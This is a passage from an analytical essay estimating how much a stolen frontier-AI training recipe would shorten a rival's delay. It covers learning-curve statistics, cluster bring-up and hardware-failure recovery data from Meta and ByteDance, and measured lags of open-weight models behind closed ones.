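A leader's own logs would settle the choice of unit more convincingly than public reports, but they would not give a precise slope. Suppose an analyst has the lengths of a leader's first five runs, adjusted for size, and the true progress ratio is 80%. The analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of time against the logarithm of the run number. If individual runs scatter around the line with a standard deviation σ, the standard error of the learning exponent is

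SE = σ / √[Σ(ln n − mean of ln n)²]

For runs one to five, ln n is 0, 0.693, 1.099, 1.386 and 1.609, with a mean of 0.958. The squared distances from the mean sum to 1.616, whose square root is 1.271. With σ at 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/1.271, or 0.236.

Fitting a line uses up two of the five data points, so the analyst has only three left to judge the scatter. With so few, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. If the fit happens to hit the true exponent, the interval is

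0.322 ± 3.18 × 0.236 = −0.43 to 1.07

Converting b back to a progress ratio with 2^(−b) gives a range from 135% down to 48%. If the leader's fifth run takes 100 days, the rival's first run could take anywhere from 50 days less to 462 days more, while the true delay is 68 days.

A standard deviation of 0.3 means that a typical run takes about a third longer than the curve predicts, or a quarter less. That is a reasonable figure for an outside analyst. Epoch AI estimates with 80% probability that GPT-4.5's training run lasted between 90 and 165 days, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.24 from uncertainty about the run's length. Adding the 20% real variation between runs used in the earlier calculation with Lafond and colleagues' formula brings the total to 0.31.

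Other assumptions change the interval a good deal:

| Data | 95% interval for the progress ratio |
|---|---|
| Runs 1 to 5 | 48% to 135% |
| Runs 1 to 5, scatter known in advance | 58% to 110% |
| Runs 1 to 5, each shock carrying over to later runs | 38% to 169% |
| Runs 4 to 8, the first three missing | 24% to 268% |
| Runs 1 to 48 | 75% to 86% |

The fourth row is probably the most realistic for an outsider, because a developer's earliest large runs are the hardest to reconstruct. Those runs are also the most informative, since experience doubles from the first run to the second but grows by only about 14% from the seventh to the eighth.

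Measuring experience by compute gives a more precise slope than counting runs, because compute varies much more than the run number. If the true ratio were 80% per doubling of compute and each run used five times as much as the last, five runs would give an interval of 71% to 91%. Lafond and colleagues point out that a slope estimate is more precise when experience fluctuates a lot. But as with factory output, if compute grows steadily, the analyst still can't separate the effect of practice from that of time.

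### Borrowing a slope, or sharing one

Taking a figure of 80% or 90% from factories avoids these wide intervals, but assumes that a training team learns as fast as the workers in some factory. The estimate is still uncertain because it depends on which factory is chosen, and no standard error measures that uncertainty.

In the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied, the fitted exponents range from 0.07 for wind turbines to 2.8 for cars, which correspond to progress ratios of 95% and 14%. The median progress ratio is about 66%, a much steeper curve than the classic airframe one. Many of these series track prices instead of labour, and the correction for missing early output makes the exponents larger, so they are a poor guide to the effect of practice alone. An analyst who used that median would estimate a delay almost three times as long as an 80% curve gives.

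A prior distribution makes the assumption explicit. The analyst states a range of plausible slopes before looking at any runs, then combines it with the data, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. For example, a prior centred on a 90% ratio, an exponent of 0.152, with a standard deviation of 0.085 puts 95% of the probability between ratios of 80% and about 101%. Five runs with a fitted ratio of 80% and a standard error of 0.236 in the exponent then get about 11% of the weight. The central estimate moves from 90% to 89%, and the range hardly narrows. The estimated delay would still depend almost entirely on the factory data, but readers could see that and dispute the prior.

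Pooling several developers' runs adds information. If four developers each supplied five runs, an analyst could give each developer its own starting time but fit one slope to all four. The interval would shrink from 48–135% to 67–95%, enough to show that runs get faster with experience. This assumes that all four learn at the same rate, though wartime shipyards did not. It also assumes that their delays are independent, although a faulty generation of chips could delay them all at once. A partly pooled model lets each developer's rate vary around a shared average and gives a somewhat wider interval.

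Developers could instead pool their forecasting errors. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) showed that, after suitable rescaling, errors for many technologies and time horizons follow a single distribution, even when the technologies improve at different rates. Pooled errors from AI developers would show how far to trust a forecast of the next run's length, even if no developer had enough runs to show it alone. But Lafond and colleagues' version for learning curves normally uses six observations to fit each slope and at least one more to test it, so a developer would need seven comparable runs to contribute one error.

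## Learning from cluster bring-up and hardware failures

A developer completes only a few large runs, but its staff may handle hundreds of hardware failures during each one. Before the first run on a new cluster, they must also get thousands of new machines working together. Both kinds of work give an analyst something to count besides runs, and the time lost to a failure is easy to express in days.

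### From delivered hardware to a working cluster

Bring-up is the work of turning newly delivered hardware into a cluster that can train reliably. During installation, technicians mount servers in racks, connect power, cooling and network cables, and load the same software on every machine. Burn-in follows, with staff running the chips at full load for hours or days so that weak parts fail before a training run depends on them. Network tests check whether data moves at the expected speed, first within a server, then between neighbouring servers, and finally across the whole building. In trial runs, staff train a small model, or a large one for a short time, and compare the results with ones they trust.

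*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of tests that the Chinese company runs when training stops for no clear reason. An Nvidia diagnostic tool checks each chip. The chips in each server then exchange data, and then neighbouring servers do the same. If everything passes, every machine performs one training step on the same small model with the same input, and the system removes any machine whose result is not identical to the last bit. A rival could use the same tests for burn-in, and would not have to write them if the stolen code included them.

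Some problems appear only at full scale. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the time Meta needed to open all the connections between chips grew from 17 seconds with 16,000 chips to about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's engineers looked for such problems before the chips arrived by imitating the large cluster on ordinary processors. In one test, the step in which groups of machines agree on which groups are healthy took 9 seconds. They reduced it to 0.7 seconds, and the step later took the same time on the real cluster. A team can therefore practise part of bring-up while it waits for hardware, though this method can't reveal faults in the chips or in the code that runs on them.

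A new cluster may also stay unreliable after training begins. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models whose developers started training on a cluster that was not yet in regular service. They say this made faulty chips more likely and required occasional maintenance and performance tests. After each error, someone had to resubmit the job by hand. Here bring-up overlaps with the first run, so the measured length of bring-up depends on when the analyst counts it as finished.

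### xAI's 122 and 92 days

The best-known bring-up times come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fortune (2024) quotes Musk as saying that xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Tennessee, in 122 days "from start to finish". xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* repeats that figure and adds that the company doubled the cluster in another 92 days. If each 100,000 chips counts as one unit, the second took 75% as long as the first, which would be a progress ratio of 75%.

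That ratio is uncertain even on xAI's own figures. The company also gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, but 122 and 92 add up to only 214. If the first stage took 122 days and the second took the rest, the second took 154 days and the ratio is 126%. The extra 62 days should count toward the second stage if xAI's staff spent them preparing the expansion, but not if they were waiting for chips or electricity. Two points from one company also can't establish a learning curve, and xAI has an interest in looking fast.

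The 122 days also include work on the building as well as bring-up. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that setting up the first 100,000 chips took only 19 days. If that is closer to the bring-up time, a rival that needed twice as long would lose less than three weeks. A vendor can also do part of this work for its customer, so a rival may be able to buy some of the experience.

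Newer accounts describe the tasks in more detail but seldom say how many days they took. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory (2026) has published teaching material based on runs on its Aurora and Polaris supercomputers. It is for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model on one, and it covers shared file systems, saved copies of the model and automatic restarts. Material like this reduces the leader's advantage because a rival can learn from it without stealing anything.

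### Goodput and recovery time

There is much better evidence on failures during training. If failures are the only cause of lost time, the share of a run that goes into useful training is

goodput = 1 − (failures per day × recovery hours / 24)

Recovery time is all the time lost to a failure. It covers noticing the failure, finding and replacing the faulty machine, restarting the job, and repeating the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

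*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually complete public record of interruptions during training. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia chips and counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributes about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty chips alone caused 148, which is 35% of the unexpected interruptions, although the paper prints 30.1%. One failure can stop the entire job because the chips work in step and each needs the others' results.

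Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. That leaves at most 130 hours for all 466 interruptions, or about 17 minutes each. If each unexpected failure took 20 minutes, the formula would give a goodput of 89%, close to Meta's figure, and about 48 days of useful training. If each took two hours, goodput would be 35% and the same training would take 136 days, which is 82 days longer.

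This assumes that machines keep failing 7.8 times a day even when the cluster is stopped for repairs, and that each failure needs a separate recovery. If failures occur only during training, the slower team still has 419, but recovering from them takes 35 days instead of 6, so the run is only 29 days longer. The real delay is probably somewhere in between, because machines can break while idle, but staff can often deal with a second fault during the same stop.

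### Learning within one run

Two hours is a plausible starting point for a team without good tools. Wan and colleagues mention one stalled job that took their engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. But a team that handles eight failures a day should improve quickly.

Suppose the rival's first recovery takes two hours and the time falls by 20% each time the number of failures handled doubles. The ninth recovery takes just under an hour. The 75th, on about the tenth day, takes half an hour, and the 419th takes 17 minutes. All 419 recoveries together take 7.3 days. A team that needed 17 minutes from the start would spend 5.0 days on them, so inexperience delays the rival by about two days.

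| Recovery time | Run length if machines also fail during repairs | Run length if they fail only during training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes throughout | 54 days | 54 days |
| 2 hours, falling 20% per doubling | 56 days | 55 days |
| 2 hours, falling 10% per doubling | 68 days | 65 days |
| 2 hours throughout | 136 days | 83 days |

The slope still matters a good deal, since on a 90% curve the rival loses 11 to 14 days compared with Meta. But these delays are much shorter than the 95 days in the example that counted runs, because a rival's experience of failures doubles more than eight times during its first run, while its experience of runs doesn't grow until the run is over. The shorter figures apply only to the leader's skill at handling failures. They don't cover mistakes such as choosing the wrong settings for a new cluster and discovering this a month later.

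On a larger cluster, staff gain experience faster, but each minute of recovery matters more. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of every 18 for training, a goodput of 44%. The formula gives the same result with 80 failures a day. Recoveries of 20 minutes, which would have been tolerable on Llama 3, would leave no time for training at all. (If the 18 minutes include only time spent training, the goodput is 64% with 10-minute recoveries and 47% with 20-minute ones.)

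Meta addressed this by dividing the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue training. The restarted group copies the model's current state from a healthy group and joins in at the next step. In an experiment with 98,000 chips, this reduced the stall per failure to three minutes, from which Salpekar and colleagues calculate a goodput of 80%. They could run only one experiment at that size, so the figure is not very precise. Still, the improvement is far larger than a team would gain from a few more weeks of practice, and a thief who stole the code would get it too.

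Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* is similarly optimistic about software. It argues that developers could train on millions of chips if they kept checkpoints in the chips' own memory, from which a job can presumably restart much faster than from remote storage. In its example, each chip fails once every 50,000 hours, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour, somewhat less often than Meta expects.

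### Meeting new kinds of failure

The 20% fall per doubling in this example is an assumption borrowed from factories. A more specific reason to expect recovery times to fall is that staff are slow the first time they see a kind of failure and faster when it recurs. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* gives a general model of this. The paper doesn't discuss computer clusters, but the model fits them quite naturally.

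Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of all failures that belong to each type, and suppose a team masters a type the first time it occurs. After D failures, the probability that the next one is of a new type is

x(D) = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^D

The factor (1 − pₖ)^D is the probability that none of the D failures so far was of type k. Multiplying it by pₖ gives the probability that the next failure is the first of type k, and the sum adds these probabilities over all types.

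Suppose a cluster has ten common types of failure that each cause 8% of the total, and forty rare ones that each cause 0.5%:

| Failures handled | Probability that the next failure is new |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 400 | 2.7% |

At Llama 3's failure rate, 50 failures take less than a week. By then the team has about an 85% chance of having seen all ten common types, but about 31 of the 40 rare types have yet to occur. Even after 400 failures, which take about 52 days, about five rare types still haven't occurred.

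The shape of the curve depends on how often each type of failure occurs. If all types are equally common, the share of new failures falls exponentially, eventually much faster than a learning curve. If a few types are common and there is a long tail of rarer ones, the share can follow a power law like Wright's. An 80% curve requires the second most common type to occur 36% as often as the first, and the tenth 3% as often. On a 90% curve these figures are 44% and 7%, because a longer tail means slower learning.

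In principle, an analyst could therefore derive a slope from a developer's failure log instead of borrowing one from aircraft factories, but the public records are too coarse. Meta's Llama 3 table has 18 categories, and one of them, "software bug", presumably covers many different problems that staff can't learn to fix all at once. The model also predicts how many failures are new, not how long recovery takes, and recovery time can't fall below the time needed to fix a familiar failure. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* warns that different mechanisms produce the same power law, so a good fit would not prove that new failure types explain the curve.

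Still, the model allows a rough check on the two-day estimate. If a new type of failure takes two hours and a familiar one takes 17 minutes, each first encounter takes an extra 103 minutes. A team with no experience can expect to meet about 45 of the 50 types in 419 failures, so it loses 77 hours, or a little over three days, to inexperience.

### What a stolen runbook removes

A runbook is written instructions for handling known failures. It might include which test to run when a particular error message appears and when to remove a machine from the job. Runbooks and the programs that automate them are probably the part of a recipe that helps most with failures.

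A runbook that covers only the ten common types would apply to 80% of the failures in the example, but it would spare the rival only ten of its 45 first encounters, saving about 17 hours. Most of the time lost to inexperience comes from the rare types, so a runbook can save most of that time only if the leader also wrote down how it handled faults it saw once or twice.

If the leader has handled 400 failures and recorded every type it saw, its runbook covers about 45 of the 50 types. The other five don't put the rival behind, because the leader hasn't seen them either. With the complete runbook, the rival would lose almost no time to unfamiliar failures compared with the leader, except on faults that the leader's staff can fix but have never written up and on faults where the runbook's entries don't apply to the rival's machines.

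Such entries may be common, because the mix of failures changes even within one company. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions during a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips. Memory faults had replaced faulty chip computation as the most common cause. Faulty computation had fallen to fourth, partly because Meta had become quicker to remove bad chips. Faults in PCIe devices, which attach to a server's internal data link, had been negligible in the previous version of the system but now caused 18% of interruptions. A firmware bug had also started to disable storage drives. A runbook stolen a year earlier would probably have contained little about the PCIe faults or the firmware bug.

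Meta's automation nevertheless found and removed the affected servers. A program that removes any server reporting serious errors doesn't need an entry for each cause. The failure-type model doesn't account for this because it assumes a team has to learn each type separately, which is a serious limitation. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* acknowledges that its model leaves out the transfer of skill from one situation to another.

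Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance system that puts clearing a fault quickly ahead of diagnosing it exactly. In 19 large jobs, removing machines that routine checks had identified fixed 33% of failures. Retrying fixed another 23%, and going back to an earlier version of the code fixed 9%. In one case, a job stalled and the system traced the problem to a set of six machines, removed all six, and restarted training with spares. Training had already resumed by the time engineers found, after several days of tests, that two of the six had defective chips.

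A rival with enough spare machines can therefore do without much of the leader's diagnostic skill, but it would still have to make the stolen software work on its own cluster. ByteDance's system relies on an internal scheduler and database, and other developers' tools probably depend on their own internal systems in similar ways. Adapting the tools would take time, although the rival could do this before its first large run.

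A rival could also practise by causing failures on purpose. Meta's engineers caused about 1,500 failures, in dozens of jobs that each used hundreds of chips, to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. They caused more than three times as many failures as the Llama 3 team handled in 54 days, and used far fewer machines. However, a team can only rehearse faults it already knows about.

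### Silent data corruption and loss spikes

The hardest faults give no error message. In silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong number and keeps running. Chips share their results at every step, so one bad value can spread through the whole model. The first visible sign is often a sudden jump in the loss, or a loss of NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result.

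Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of the 678 interruptions to silent corruption and other numerical problems. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values out of the model's two trillion had suddenly become enormous. The engineers worked out which server held those values and then tested that server.

Wan and colleagues report that NaN values made up only 0.3% of incidents at ByteDance but took an average of 71 minutes each to resolve. The most common incidents, labeled CUDA errors after Nvidia's programming system, took an average of 93 seconds. If those averages held across the company, resolving NaN values would have taken about a third as much total time as resolving CUDA errors, even though CUDA errors were 135 times as common.

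A runbook is less useful here because the symptom doesn't identify the cause. A NaN can come from bad data, a bug in the code or a faulty chip, and the fault may not reappear when engineers test for it. One ByteDance chip made errors only with certain types of data, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find it. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of these faults.

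Staff may therefore see such a fault several times without learning how to deal with it. The failure-type model can allow for this by assuming that the team has only some chance of learning from each encounter. If that chance is one half, the share of failures that the team has not mastered after 400 failures rises from 2.7% to 7%. A leader's long experience is worth more in this case, because a team learns so little from its first few encounters.

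Even here, some of the skill has moved into software. When its other checks don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance's system divides the machines into groups and repeats part of the training in each one, then divides them differently and tries again. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the fault might appear first in the group from 12 to 15 and then in the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19, which points to machine 13 because it is the only one in both. The system needed this procedure for only 1.2% of failures in the large jobs. Anyone with the code could use it, though somebody would still have to decide what to do if the fault didn't reappear.

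Goodput can also miss part of the damage, because training time that the developer keeps counts as useful even if the model has become slightly worse. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, points out that ByteDance's system looks for a fivefold jump in the loss or in the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the model. By the time the system detects a jump, the corruption has already reached the model. An inexperienced rival could therefore have excellent goodput and a disappointing model.

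Some loss spikes come from the data or from settings that make training unstable, rather than from hardware. The usual remedies are to skip the offending data or change the settings. Judging when to do this is a classic example of tacit knowledge, but the rival may not need much of it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes its recipe as very stable and reports few loss spikes and no intervention to correct a diverging run. A rival that copied such a recipe exactly would inherit most of that stability. It would need the judgment if differences in its hardware forced it to change something, such as how it divides the work between chips.

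### From OPT-175B to automated recovery

Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it trained on 992 chips in 2022, shows how much of the work of recovering from failures people used to do by hand. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions within two weeks, based on Meta's records. A talk on sam.onl (2026) counts 35 manual restarts and over 100 machines that Meta had to swap out. Two years after OPT-175B, the much larger Llama 3 run needed significant manual work only three times in 54 days.

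Failures also became rarer in proportion to the number of chips:

| Training job | Chips | Unplanned interruptions per day | Per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, two weeks | 992 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 9,600 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | about 9 | 0.29 |
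| Meta, largest cluster | about 100,000 | 80 | 0.80 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the companies count interruptions differently. The ByteDance rows count the incidents that its system resolved and exclude restarts that engineers requested. The row for Meta's recurring job assumes eight chips per server. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* mentions 38,236 explicit failures alongside ByteDance's three-month job, but that total covers all 778,135 training jobs on the company's platform. The three-month job had 175 incidents, including the requested restarts.

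Part of the improvement since OPT-175B came from better hardware. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that the type of chip Meta used for Llama 3 runs twice as long between failures as the type it used for OPT-175B. That would account for a factor of two in a sixfold fall. A rival with comparable chips gets this part of the improvement without practice. The last row also shows that progress can reverse, perhaps because the largest cluster was new or because it spanned several buildings.

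Recovery has become faster too. Meta's recurring job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. It was interrupted about nine times a day, so each interruption can have taken at most five to eight minutes on average, compared with 17 minutes for Llama 3. ByteDance's three-month job spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. Wan and colleagues found that keeping a few tested machines on standby made restarts up to 11 times faster than requesting all the machines again, and that changing the code without rebuilding the whole job saved about as much time.

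These are mostly improvements in software and organisation, and both companies have published how their systems work. Failure handling therefore gives little lasting advantage over a rival that reads the literature, and even less over one that has stolen the code. An estimate that assumes the rival starts with as much manual work as OPT-175B required would probably overstate its delay today.

People do still intervene, mostly for other reasons. Engineers at ByteDance stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, which was 17% of all incidents. Many of these changes helped. During the two large jobs, better code raised computing speed to 1.25 times its initial level in one and 1.58 times in the other. Goodput leaves this out because it measures how long the cluster trains, not how fast. A thief who took the code at the end of the second job would start at the higher speed,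 a gain that could easily outweigh a few days of clumsy recoveries. Late in the jobs, however, the engineers added a feature for training on longer texts, and the new code failed several times. A rival that develops the recipe further will also run into problems of its own.

There is much less published evidence on AI agents that watch training runs. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier system that combines fixed rules with a language model that reads a job's logs after the job has stopped. They think this system improves diagnosis but point out that it doesn't use information from the running job, which engineers need when a fault leaves no clear trace in the logs. There seems to be no public record of an agent taking over a large run's difficult cases, such as silent corruption.

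If agents do become good at this work, how much they help a rival that steals the recipe will depend on which model they run on. The rival could copy the agent's instructions and tools with the rest of the code, and would have the same help as the leader if the agent ran on a model that anyone can use. If the agent ran on the leader's own unreleased model, a rival that stole only the recipe would lack the model's weights and would have to find a substitute or rely on its own staff.

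## Comparing the estimates with observed lags

For the slopes that seem defensible, the calculated first-run delay ranges from a few days to about three months. Without training logs from a known thief, the only check on these figures is an indirect comparison with developers that have caught up with a leader, as far as anyone knows without its recipe.

### How far open models trail

Most published lags concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months since January. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly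 better. They used a lenient standard, under which an open model counted as having caught up if it outscored the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate raises the lag to six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Developers of open models also seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models* measures the lag on each of 17 benchmarks as the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. The lag is 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies,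 and these versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar discrepancy for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, some of them private, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and models the probability of success as 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then compares the model's ability with the trend for American models.

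The lag also depends on the type of task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

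| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Clark, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |

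Later reports disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models' shortfall in benchmark scores shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October. Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs.

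Four months is therefore near the bottom of the range, and eight is at least as defensible. All these figures compare finished models by release date, so they combine time spent finding methods, time spent training and any delay before release.

### How followers caught up

Epoch AI describes two cases that give some idea of how that time divides. In the first, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team knew roughly how the system was organised, but not its exact architecture, its training techniques or the error measure it was trained to reduce. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much computing power.

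RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips. If that was the only full run, the final training took about an eighth of the seven months, and most of the rest presumably went into working out what to train. A stolen recipe would have removed much of that work and might also have closed the ten-point gap in accuracy. Because of that gap, the seven months understate how far behind the team was. The case is weak evidence about running large clusters, since a 64-chip run is small by frontier standards.

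The other case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for o1.

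Epoch AI also passes on a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If this is true, a team that already trains frontier models can quickly turn a fairly general idea into a method that works in the laboratory, though producing a finished model would take longer. It is also unclear from the rumour how much Anthropic knew before the announcement.

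### An insider's estimate and a forecaster's assumption

*How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, contains a figure that might seem to measure a recipe's value directly. Buck Shlegeris, who drafted it, imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know n months from now and the private information he would get as an employee of a frontier AI company. He would value the two equally at n = 2.5, and the median answer from the company staff he asked was similar.

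But he was judging how useful the information would be for making AI go well, and he already hears a lot from researchers at these companies. He considers secrets about safety work the most important and secrets about algorithms and architecture the least. A rival that wants to copy a model would rank them in nearly the reverse order. One of his reasons for thinking that companies have few important technical secrets is that open models are not far behind, so his 2.5 months isn't independent evidence of a short lag.

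In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) assumes that China stays about six months behind the United States until it steals a model's weights in early 2027. Dean takes this lag from the wider scenario rather than deriving it. He polled security professionals at two workshops about such things as spies and the difficulty of securing weights, but not about the lag. The six-month lag is between models inside the companies, whereas Epoch AI's four-month lag is between public releases.

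The forecast's own figures provide a check on the assumed six-month lag. Dean projects a "hacking horizon", which is the length of hacking task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a team of five top experts would need. For the leading American company, the horizon is 10 minutes in December 2024, 50 minutes in December 2025 and 5 hours in December 2026. For the leading Chinese company, it is 12 minutes in December 2025 and 2 hours in December 2026. If the American horizon grows exponentially between those dates, the Chinese company is about eleven months behind at the end of 2025 and about six months behind at the end of 2026. The assumed lag therefore fits the later date, at least for hacking, but not the earlier one.

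### The lag as an upper limit

Observed lags suggest an upper limit on how far behind an experienced rival would be after a theft. A rival that trails by four months without the recipe could ignore it, so having the recipe shouldn't make the lag longer. Using the recipe should bring the lag below four months, because the rival would no longer need time to find the same methods itself.

The limit applies to the total lag, which includes more than the first-run delay. Suppose that a rival with a transferred share of 0.3 steals the recipe on the day the leader releases its model and starts training at once. In the eight-run example on the 80% curve, its run would finish 136 days (about four and a half months) later, with inexperience accounting for only 36 of those days. That total lag would be longer than the one Epoch AI measures for open models.

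The explanation is that real followers start work before the leader's release. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly knew how to copy a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. A four-month lag would leave only one month for everything else, so followers must already be working on similar methods when the leader's model appears. The limit holds for a rival that adds the stolen recipe to work in progress, as a sensible thief would, but it could fail for one that abandons a good programme to copy somebody else's.

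Followers also learn from published papers, and some may have stolen secrets without anyone finding out. Dean thinks a fairly amateur attempt at theft could succeed against American companies, where about 1,000 employees can probably reproduce important insights from memory. The limit still holds for such followers, since a thief can read the same papers, but it may not hold if leaders publish much less in the future. Published methods evidently leave a good deal to find out, since MiniMax and Z.ai devote much of their computing power to experiments.

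Distillation is a more serious problem for the argument, because it lets a follower match a leader's scores without matching its methods. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from R1 to give much smaller models a large share of R1's reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several. Shlegeris notes that the lag in capability therefore understates the lag in algorithms.

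If a leader restricted access to its models, followers could no longer train on their outputs, and the four-month lag would probably grow. A stolen recipe could make up for some of this loss, but perhaps not all, because some of the leader's training data might come from its own earlier models. For a rival without access to those outputs, the eight to ten months measured on private tests are a safer limit than four, though the followers in those tests may also have used distillation.

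Hiring could explain a short lag too, since engineers take tacit knowledge with them when they move. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian names two prominent researchers who returned from the United States and are now the chief executive of Moonshot AI and the chief AI scientist of Tencent. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and Qian estimates that salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of American ones. DeepSeek and its peers have therefore stayed within months of the frontier without hiring large numbers of the leaders' staff. This supports the limit for a thief that can't hire them either, although a few well-placed people could pass on the most useful lessons.

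Unequal computing power makes the limit looser than it needs to be. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, while the delay calculations assume that the rival has as much as the leader. Some of the observed lag therefore comes from having fewer chips, and that part could be large. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, matched GPT-5 on CAISI's tests eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, with about a seventh of the computing power by Epoch AI's estimates. At the average rate of progress cited earlier, better methods would have roughly halved the computing power needed in that time. DeepSeek used about a third of that halved amount. Distillation may account for much of the difference, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the comparison gives no sign that DeepSeek is worse at training models. With as many chips as OpenAI,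 it might have trailed by much less.

A leader may also finish a model long before releasing it. According to *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI completed the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept the work behind o1 secret for ten months. Counting from the start of those ten months, DeepSeek's R1 was 14 months behind instead of four. This somewhat exaggerates the lag, because OpenAI had only an early version of o1 at that point and DeepSeek must have had R1 for some time before releasing it. Competition has since shortened these delays, but an analyst estimating the lag behind a leader's internal models still needs to add the time the leader holds a model back and subtract the time the follower does. If the leader waits three months and the follower waits one, a four-month public lag becomes a six-month internal lag.

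### Novices and new entrants

None of this limits the delay for a rival that has never trained a large model. Such a rival can also ignore the recipe, but its own lag may be several years. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have trained many models, and Epoch AI measures the lag using the best open model on each day. Four months is therefore the lag of the fastest experienced follower at any given time, and a typical one is further behind.

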